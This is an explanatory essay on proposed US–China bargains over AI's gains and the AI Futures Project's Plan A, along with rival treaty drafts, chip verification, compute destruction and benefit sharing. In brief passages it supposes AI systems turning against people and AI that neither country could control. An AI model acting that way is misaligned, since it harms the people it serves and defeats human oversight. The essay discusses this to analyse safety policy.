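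Both the total gains and the shares are uncertain. Forethought gives an example with two people, Annie and Bob, who will each receive either 100 units or 10. Only Bob minds risk. He promises Annie 30 units if the gains are large, and she promises him 8 if they are small. The deal raises Annie's expected holding from 55 units to 66. Bob's uncertain holding becomes worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. By the same reasoning, a cautious state might do better with a guaranteed minimum than with a fixed percentage.

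### The case against settling early

The main objection is that people would make enormous, irreversible decisions before they were wise enough to. Forethought worries about people who later realise that their reasoning was bad from the start, for example because they had no idea what they would one day want the resources for. This is unlike the harmless regret of buying insurance for a house that doesn't burn down. A government could make the same error in reasoning by following AI advice that its officials don't fully understand.

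Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The state gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became very rich.

Several safeguards could limit the damage. A deal could expire or come up for review, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The parties could agree to let a future AI model cancel a badly conceived deal. Forethought suggests letting individuals stake no more than perhaps 10% of their future resources. A cap would work well for states too. If the winner in Forethought's model owed the loser only a tenth, an even chance of winning or losing would be worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units,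 compared with 100 without a deal.

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew replies proposing different agreements. Michael Dickens argued that if the United States and China are willing to cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. OscarD feared wars and threats between two camps expanding into space, and preferred a single superintelligence that both countries would build and influence. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and letting wiser people work out the terms later. That would prevent some early mistakes, but the loser would depend on the winner's interpretation of the principles.

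Dickens's objection matters most for a grand bargain, because a promise to share the gains weakens the motive to race but doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. Two states could sign it and keep building an unsafe AI.

### What very large gains change

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. An essay he published under the same title in 2024 argues that growth on that scale would weaken the motive to fight over shares.

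Suppose two states each hold half of today's resources, and every tenfold increase in a state's resources counts as a gain of 1. If total resources grow by 50%, a state that keeps its half gains 0.18, while one that takes 90% gains 0.43, more than twice as much. If total resources grow a thousandfold, the gains are 3.00 and 3.26, so taking 90% instead of half adds less than a tenth to the gain.

The effect is clearest when grabbing more is risky. Suppose a failed grab leaves a state with only what it has today. With 50% growth, a grab for 90% is worth trying even with a 59% chance of failure. With thousandfold growth, it is worth trying only if that chance is below 8%.

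On a logarithmic scale, abundance does nothing to discourage a grab that is sure to succeed, because raising one's share from half to 90% adds about 0.26 with or without abundance. Drexler acknowledges that such a scale values every doubling equally, but replies that real people would care much more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a vast fortune. His essay also assumes that leaders face one big decision about a transformed world. If they face a series of small ones, each could look like ordinary competition.

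MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument but warn that a few people might capture the gains. Rendall and colleagues list the end of scarcity among the hopes for AI, and refer readers to Jens Jørund Tyssedal's contrary paper, *The Mirage of Abundance*. Drexler identifies the most serious limits, which are that a larger total can't give everyone high status and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

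### Rank and security

Only one of two states can be first, even if both become richer. A state's security also depends partly on how it compares with its rivals, because a rival can turn wealth into weapons. According to Wikisum's summary of Fearon's article, this makes resources hard to bargain over, since neither state can credibly promise to use what it gains only for peaceful purposes. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains.

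Abundance could make the imbalance of power between countries worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a country that is the first to exploit the resources of the solar system. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could become far larger than industry on Earth. A country with a temporary technological lead could come to dominate all the others without attacking them or making them poorer, and everyone's income might even rise.

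In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's advantage reflects both how much the loser benefits from the winner's AI and how quickly winning turns into military power. Payments solve only part of the problem because they change how much the loser benefits but do little about how quickly the winner gains military power.

One proposed remedy is mutual vulnerability, in which each side keeps a way to disable the other's AI. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that both superpowers remained exposed to retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops a version for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and a draft agreement called Plan A relies on a mutual threat to data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres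 could start a nuclear war. Mutual vulnerability is most useful while both sides depend on a few large sites that the other can find. It would fail if one side's AI became able to protect those sites or work without them.

Another remedy is to build weapons that are useful only for defence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses "active shields", which could fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to be able to inspect these shields, and the shields would have to make up most of the arsenal. Their software would also have to withstand attempts by either side to fake or hide an attack. A weapon that switches off outside a permitted area is more realistic, because it only has to detect its own location. Drexler thinks that unequal states can be secure from each other, but the essay defers the explanation, so the abundance argument covers wealth much better than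 power.

### When power shifts during the deal

Suppose the two states in the square-root example agree to split the gains equally. The stronger one needs a share of at least 0.347 and gets 0.5, so it prefers the deal to racing. But if its chance of winning later rises from 70% to more than 84%, it would do better to break the deal and race.

This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how it can lead to war. A state that is strong now but expects to weaken will keep the peace only if its rival promises it a large enough share in future. Once the rival is stronger, it will want to break that promise, and if power shifts far and fast enough, it certainly will. The strong state foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage. If AI progress becomes very fast, whichever country expects to fall behind will have the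 same motive.

The parties could adjust the shares as power shifts. This would make the deal easier to keep, because fixed shares tempt the leader to break it. Forethought suggests that a first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. But each side would then race to be in a stronger position for the next round. Adjustable shares would also protect the loser much less than fixed ones. If the American chance of winning had risen to 99% by the time of the new talks, the United States would demand at least 91% of the total.

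A better approach is to stop power from shifting so far. In a staged exchange, each side gives up or builds a little at a time and waits for the other to do the same. If one grows too fast, the other retaliates, so a side that cheats even a little loses all the later stages. Forethought says this works only if each side can observe the other's strength, no single betrayal is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Under the SALT and START nuclear treaties, the two sides monitored each other through satellites and inspections. AI is harder to monitor because a state might secretly develop the technology it needs to break away. Staged exchange therefore suits the years when neither side is close to superintelligence, and it becomes less reliable as they approach it.

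### After one side has won

Once a state has safely built superintelligence, it no longer needs protection against losing the race. If it owes its rival half of the gains, keeping the promise is worth 0.707 to it in the square-root example, and taking everything is worth 1. It will keep the promise only if breaking it brings a penalty of at least 0.293 on the same scale, or if trying to take everything has more than a 29% chance of leaving it with nothing. If its advantage is decisive, that chance is close to zero.

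Modest promises already provide much of the insurance in Forethought's model, and they are also easier to enforce. If the winner owes only a tenth, a 5% chance of losing everything is enough to make it pay.

Patell and Guest study a less demanding promise, that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In their model, an aggressive American government would gain V from exploiting its advantage, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival doesn't know which kind it faces and must decide whether to attack before it is too late. If the United States would lose m by breaking the promise, the promise is credible when m is at least as large as V. Spending money in advance to show good faith wouldn't help the rival tell which kind it faces, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too while it waited to become strong enough.

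The loss from a damaged reputation is unlikely to be as large as V. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest add that governments change, so a leader who makes a sincere promise may not be in office when the advantage arrives. A promise to share the gains is even harder to keep, because the winner has to continue handing over something of value as well as leave its rival alone.

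Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a neutral party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its word. AI chips are a good candidate because the United States could use them remotely while they stayed in a country it didn't control. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But a sum that seems large today might be trivial to a country with superintelligence, which might also take the chips back by force.

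Forethought goes further and imagines an impartial military, built jointly by the two countries and run by AI systems according to the treaty. In the past, a world police force strong enough to do its job would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI could resist capture. The two powers could also merge some functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, until each depended on the other. A joint enforcer is the most complete answer to the commitment problem, but it requires both countries to trust an AI with overwhelming force before anyone knows how to make AI reliably follow instructions.

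**AI-assisted commitment.** A state could also bind itself by giving an AI system the power to retaliate against cheating, or to damage the state's own assets if the state itself cheats. Patell and Guest compare the second idea to the Iran nuclear deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A rival would still have to check that the AI worked as described, that no secret system lay outside the AI's control, and that the AI wouldn't help build a successor without the same limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them.

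Timing is also a problem, because the best moment to sign is before anyone knows who will win, but the AI that could enforce the deal may not exist until the winner is clear. Forethought acknowledges that early deals would rely on untested enforcement. It is unsure whether a power-sharing deal could hold, though it is more hopeful than not.

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. In the square-root example, a deal is worth signing as long as each state thinks the chance that the other will cheat and take everything is below about 36%. The threshold would be 16% if the value of a share were proportional to its size. Patell and Guest also point out that rivals may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, or may expect it to be temporary, in which case a promise needs to hold only until they catch up. The proposed remedies are fairly convincing if the winner is stronger but still vulnerable,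 but weak if nobody can hurt it.

### Countries that cannot disrupt a deal

The models imply that a country with no chance of winning the race would accept any share of the gains, even zero, so the leading states don't have to offer it anything. The square-root example leaves 0.589 to spare, but the inequality doesn't require the United States or China to give any of it away. A country that could host a forbidden project has some leverage, but one without the electricity for large data centres has almost none.

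Uncertainty about who will win the race doesn't help these countries either. Forethought compares early deals to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will occupy. The United States and China are in that situation while either could win, but most other countries already know that they won't.

A major power would lose little by giving away a small share of its gains. In Forethought's model, a power with 5,000 units that gave away 1% of them would lose about a thousandth of the value it places on its holdings. If the two powers mainly care about their rank relative to each other, they could both give the same proportion without changing it. This removes one reason to refuse, but the powers would still need a motive for giving.

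Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) offers one model for dividing the gains. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose each of two leading states values a dollar that reaches the poor, from any source, as much as 60 cents spent on itself. Neither will give a dollar alone, because it would get only 60 cents of benefit. But if each gives a dollar on condition that the other does too, each gets $1.20 of benefit from the two dollars given. A grand bargain would be a natural place to make that exchange. The argument works only if both governments already care about poverty abroad, and in this example they would have to value each dollar given at more than 50 cents.

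Even a generous promise would be fragile, because the recipients couldn't punish a winner that stopped paying. They would be safer with things the giver can't take back, such as money paid upfront or equipment on their own soil, than with a percentage of future gains. But if those gains turn out to be enormous, a country that takes a small payment now could give up far more than it receives, as the Russians who sold their privatization vouchers did.

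## Draft agreements between the leading states

Anyone drafting an agreement has to decide which chips inspectors will count and what happens if a party withdraws, whereas a mathematical model can treat the chance of cheating as an unspecified variable.

The most detailed attempt at a draft agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A is a story rather than a treaty text. It follows the world year by year, assuming that the US government makes only good decisions while other governments behave as they normally would.

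Plan A's authors recommend it but don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who wrote up an interview with Kokotajlo, report that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. The critic Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives their individual estimates as 3–15%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

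### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election, the next president offers China a deal, and the inspection system is ready in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains these steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

The two governments would start with new chips. Few companies can design AI chips and few factories can make them. Alexander thinks they are all in the United States, China or countries that one of the two can easily pressure. Both governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests and leverage of their own, and would demand something in return.

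Inspectors would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power stations produce, and sales records would lead to many of the others. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that this would locate 98.5% of the world's AI chips. Each country would move its chips into registered data centres, where the other's auditors could see what the chips were doing. Under the plan, all training of new models would stop during this period while the governments negotiated, but companies could keep running the models they already had.

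When training resumed, companies would have to publish their research methods, a rule Plan A calls total research transparency. They would not publish the trained models. A secret project could use a powerful open-weight model to speed up its own research, and anyone could remove the model's safeguards. Plan A would therefore end the training of new open-weight models after 2030.

Publication would also make research less profitable, because competitors could copy each discovery. The authors welcome this. They want AI to improve mainly through more compute, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but can't copy a data centre. However, one of them has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

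The two governments would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at the level of top human experts and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, if the alignment work had succeeded, they would give AI systems a veto over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons.

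Plan A also caps every country's economic growth at one doubling a year, which addresses the worry that one country could become dominant just by growing faster. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would become nine times larger relative to China's within ten years.

Plan A does not call for a permanent halt, because its authors expect any agreement to fail eventually. Friedman cites their analysis, which puts the chance of Plan A collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also make secret projects easier over time, so the authors want the hardest alignment work finished within a decade or two.

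### Can inspectors watch the chips?

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why so many drafts focus on compute. Frontier AI requires it, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments can also restrict and count chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, simple devices in each data centre would monitor the chips. Both sides would also build a jointly trusted data centre that could check claims about a model without revealing the model or its users' data.

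Money is a minor obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that the later cost would be perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Time is a bigger obstacle. Friedman points out that the scenario allows about three years for everything, but the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and honest reporting as not started or behind schedule. IFP, an American think tank, wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre as a prototype, which the United States could do without waiting for China.

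Inspections would not find every chip. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide in early 2029.

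That is fewer than the 660,000 smugglers had brought into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's middle estimate. But even if all the smuggled chips stayed hidden and still worked, they would be only about 0.3% of the 2029 total, which is well within the project's range.

One reader couldn't see why a secret project would need more than a decade, given that the pause begins only about a year before someone would have built superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the last year of a normal race would use hundreds of times more compute than the secret project has. That reply depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. If someone found a much more efficient algorithm, total research transparency would help spread it, and the hidden chips would matter far more.

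The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret Chinese effort would win at under 10%, and concludes that China wouldn't think it worth trying. A reader of its blog disagreed, arguing that China would benefit from slowing the United States even if its own secret effort failed. The objection is fair, because a low chance of winning deters cheating only if getting caught carries a serious penalty.

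Officials might also ignore what the inspectors find. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in Plan A's own stories of failure, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee and decision-makers approve risky systems because they want to believe they have succeeded.

### Destroying compute if the deal fails

Plan A makes its own collapse more dangerous by letting data centres grow while it holds AI capabilities back. Tom Davidson estimates the effect in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

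One proposal, "mutually assured compute destruction", is related to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China would build its new data centres in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own data centres rather than let the other capture them, leaving the world with roughly the compute it had before the deal.

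Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States breaks the deal and starts an intelligence explosion. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's. By then, the Americans may have copied their improved AI to a safe place. Both countries would also still have their old chips in storage, but China's stored compute would be only a tenth of America's. If the new data centres were still standing in 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States. China would therefore damage its own chances by punishing the United States.

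Fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it would discourage them from enforcing the agreement. The penalty would also have to include destroying chip factories and robots, since these could quickly rebuild the data centres. By the late 2030s, these targets would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to relax export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects enormously greater pressure against destroying an economy.

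A third strong power makes enforcement even harder. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Davidson would rather cap the amount of hardware and let software improve slowly. If that proved too risky, governments could add data centres later, but they would find it very hard to give up ones they had already built. The disadvantage is that software leaks to secret projects. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. Davidson's argument about China's choice gives good reason to doubt that compute destruction is reliable.

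### What Plan A offers other countries

Other countries would join once the United States and China had agreed. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander says that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI, but calls it "a nice gesture". The bargaining models predict this treatment for countries that can't disrupt a deal.

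The gesture could still be large. In the scenario, countries other than the United States and China hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040, up from 12% before the deal, but that figure combines rich and poor countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the eventual members as countries that control major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain, which few poorer countries do. In Alexander's account, Americans would receive a dividend of $25,000 per person in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, but there is no such figure for anyone else.

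Mongolia has the clearest role of any poorer country. It would host American data centres in exchange for payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. It would also become a military target, since it was chosen for being so exposed to China. A reader pointed out that Mongolia's whole power grid has a capacity of only about two gigawatts, and a co-author replied that new power stations would be built alongside the data centres.

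Poorer countries would also lose new open-weight models and the independence these give them. In exchange, they could read the published research, and the scenario gives middle powers some compute as a condition of joining. The scenario projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading laboratory. Everyone else would still depend on foreign suppliers but would have more to choose from.

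### Stopping sooner, building together or sharing models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, would stop AI development much earlier. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The agreement would require monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP and ban all training above 10²⁴. It would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the 10²⁴ limit.

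The rules on compute cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. At $40,000 per chip, 16 chips cost about $640,000, so the rules would apply to many universities and small companies. The low limit also means that secretly training a large model on a cluster small enough to escape the rules would be slow. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the banned level.

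MIRI's draft also restricts research that could make powerful AI possible on less hardware, while Plan A would have companies publish such research. A reader of Plan A who prefers restrictions argued that almost every important advance in AI had spread because researchers gave it away. Another reader replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could use it secretly. Publishing the algorithm would remove that advantage but give everyone else the algorithm too, so neither rule is safe if such an algorithm exists.

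An executive council led by the United States and China would oversee MIRI's agreement. Countries that joined could get chips to run existing models. Those that refused might get no chips, and members could disrupt any dangerous project they started. The main obligation resembles Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and signatories would have to help enforce the ban against non-members or at least not obstruct enforcement. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of AI, and that inspections could expose secrets.

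The choice between MIRI's draft and Plan A depends largely on how long a deal would last. If it held for several decades, an early halt would avoid both the danger of building expert-level AI and the huge stock of compute that worries Davidson. If it collapsed within ten years, an early halt would leave the world with less alignment research when the race resumed. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

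A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would make a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This would remove the competition that leads developers to cut corners, but whoever controlled the consortium would have extraordinary power.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a version without China. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, with votes in proportion to their investment. Countries outside the project would receive equity if they were in good standing and lose all AI-related trade otherwise. Equity is a more definite promise than Plan A's unspecified share of wealth. But China would face a larger and better-funded rival,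 so the project might win the race instead of ending it.

A conditional treaty requires less sacrifice at the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, recommends that companies submit to audits of their models, security and management once they pass a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Two governments that disagree about the danger could both sign, because the sceptical one would not expect a pause.

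Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, made a similar suggestion in response to Plan A. People who disagree about AI could choose warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, and agree to consider a slowdown if enough of them appeared. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, since developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. Countries would find a conditional treaty easier to sign but harder to act on, because they would have to argue about the danger again when they had the most to lose by stopping.

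William MacAskill's proposed global convention would leave even more to be negotiated later. Governments would agree beforehand on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Once that point was reached, the United States would briefly pause frontier development and call a convention to write the necessary treaties. The negotiators would know much more than they do now, but they would have very little time, and by then it might be clear who was going to win.

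Under LawAI's proposal, the United States and China would share their best models instead of stopping development. That would weaken the motive to race but wouldn't make the models any safer. The two countries could still build an AI that neither could control, and both would have it at the same time.

| Draft | What stops | What members share | Who decides | How members detect and punish cheating | What third countries get |
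|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | AI above a rising ceiling; new open-weight models | Research methods, access to AI, some wealth | The US and China, by bargaining | Chip counts and audits; destruction of new data centres | Data centres, access and a share of wealth, with little say |
| MIRI's agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some research | Chips for running existing models | An executive council led by the US and China | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s; disruption of banned projects | Access to chips if they join |
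| MAGIC | Advanced AI outside the consortium | The consortium's benefits | The member states | A ban that members enforce | Benefits if they sign |
| Conditional treaty | Development that auditors judge too risky | Audit findings and standards | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits above a compute threshold; orders to pause | Incentives to join |
| Global convention | Frontier development, briefly | Left to the convention | The states that attend | Left to the convention | Left to the convention |
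| LawAI's model sharing | Nothing | The best models, through a joint laboratory | The US and China | Both countries work inside the laboratory | No membership |

The drafts are vaguest about money. MIRI's draft sets exact limits on chips and training, while Plan A specifies exactly where the data centres would go but not how much other countries would receive.

### Who settles a dispute?

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal, because the plan explains how governments would see and destroy each other's compute but not how they would agree on its use. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi gives way.

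According to the essay, governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. Treaties usually offer a procedure that limits the use of raw power, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Any procedure would be hard to write here, because a vote between two countries can end in a tie and neither would want a third country to break it.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had considered adding more structure but decided against it. The author invited critics to propose something better, and argued that even shouting matches between well-informed leaders would be better than the present race.

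The critic answered that ambiguity makes the threat of destruction especially dangerous. Radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, but whether a training method is about to cause an intelligence explosion is a matter of opinion. A government might also destroy its rival's compute for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy depended less on AI. The reply to the critic shows that Plan A could be better than no agreement, but it doesn't explain why a government would feel safe signing it.

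### Surveillance

Plan A would give inspectors physical access to data centres that run nearly everything in the economy, including people's conversations with AI. The same critical essay warns that governments could use this access to spy on almost anyone. The plan provides for zero data retention, under which a company stores nothing that users write, but the essay reports that the strict form covers at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A looser form covers up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. At those limits, the strict form would cover about a millionth of the computing power.

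One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan could work with much more private computing and even without the ban on open-weight models, and that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except a full shutdown. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies but don't affect most people. Conversations with AI already aren't fully private, since OpenAI reviews some users' conversations for signs of violence.

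The comparison with medicines works for factory inspections and sales records but is weaker for AI conversations, because a pharmacy's records don't reveal a company's plans or a politician's strategy. Alexander also concedes that a less idealistic government could keep the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and drop the requirement to publish research. The threat of destruction wouldn't protect users' privacy, since neither superpower would have much reason to punish the other for spying on its own citizens.

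### Would both countries sign?

The authors expect China to sign because it is losing the race. The critical essay questions whether China would see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries. One of the authors accepted that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since whichever country is falling behind gains more from a deal.

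That seems to contradict the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the weaker state is harder to persuade. The different terms of the two agreements explain this. Under the moratorium they model, the stronger state probably still wins the race. Plan A gives the weaker state its rival's research and time to build more data centres, so it has a good chance of catching up.

Friedman's main objection is that those same terms could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment, but it would be hard to persuade Americans to accept one that ended it. Friedman argues that verifying compliance can't make a deal possible if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Mowshowitz also doubts that the two countries' demands overlap, although he notes that other deals have looked impossible until the pressure became great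 enough.

Under the inequality from the models, the disagreement depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose again that the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race, and that Plan A carries Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people, so suppose racing carries a 50% risk. The United States then needs at least 41% of the gains and China at least 18%, so both would accept an equal split. If the risk from racing is only 20%, the United States needs at least 66% and rejects an equal split. It would accept half only if the risk were about 39% or higher.

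Risk aversion could make half acceptable even without any such danger, as in the square-root example. Friedman is therefore right that inspections can't produce a bargain by themselves, but a bargain may be possible if American leaders fear disaster or defeat enough.

Leaders also have interests of their own. Friedman argues that the Chinese Communist Party could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI that exposes its research and limits its armed forces. In the United States, a president would need companies, Congress and the courts to cooperate, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose it.

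Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, such as crisis hotlines and shared tests for catastrophic capabilities. Kokotajlo now also favours a more gradual start, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match the rules. This approach works only if slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, as Kokotajlo expects.

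## Ways to share AI's gains with poorer countries

Plan A and most other drafts promise poorer countries a share of AI's gains without specifying what they would receive. The share could be money, computing power, access to AI models, or the technology and skills to build their own. The giver can take back some of these but not others.

Donors want to be able to withdraw the benefits they share, because a country that could lose them has a reason to keep its promises. Recipients want secure access, because if their hospitals and tax offices depend on a foreign model, its supplier can disrupt them.

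### Reasons to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* gives several reasons for sharing, and they favour different kinds of help. If the goal is economic growth, cash and cheap access to models are suitable because people can use them straight away. A country needs chips, data and training to gain technological self-determination, which is the ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs. A leading state that wants allies and customers will prefer to offer services tied to its own companies. For example, the US Export-Import Bank finances poorer countries' purchases of American AI.

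In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from transformative technologies, including people who had no part in making them. Their reasons include human rights, the luck of where people are born, and the shared stock of knowledge behind every invention. They also see advantages in giving technology instead of aid money, which often comes with conditions. But they acknowledge that the human rights argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, so on its own it would justify a decent minimum for everyone but not an equal share of the gains.

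*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper, proposes three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. Transferring technology can conflict with containing dangerous capabilities, because the chips that train a model to recognise crop diseases could also help train one that designs pathogens.

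### What a country could receive

| Form | Who pays | Who controls it afterwards | Can the giver take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI companies, taxpayers or a global fund | The recipient | Only future payments | Very little, though it can buy chips |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Governments, donors or development banks | Mainly the recipient | Not easily, unless they need remote permission to run | Yes, in large numbers |
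| Cloud computing | Cloud companies or whoever subsidises them | The cloud company | Yes, at once | Somewhat, but the company can monitor use |
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | The developer or whoever subsidises it | The developer | Yes, at once | Somewhat, but the developer can block requests |
| Open-weight models | The developer; users pay to run them | Anyone who downloads them | No | Yes, if the model is powerful enough |
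| Technology and skills | Governments, companies and universities | The people who learn them | No | Depends on what is taught |

**Compute.** States could build a shared pool of computing power, much as European countries pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Providing cloud access is safer than handing over chips because the cloud company can check whether a customer is training a high-risk model. *Options and Motivations* warns that compute alone may achieve little in a country without enough engineers, data or electricity.

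**Access to models.** In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year, more than a fifth of the average income even in the richest low-income country. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could subsidise access instead, as donors do for vaccines. Even free subscriptions would not reach most people in sub-Saharan Africa, where 37% of the population was online in 2023.

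A supplier can't cut off access to an open-weight model, but it can't stop misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can contain such a model after its release. A developer could reduce the danger by releasing weaker models openly and keeping the most capable ones on its own servers.

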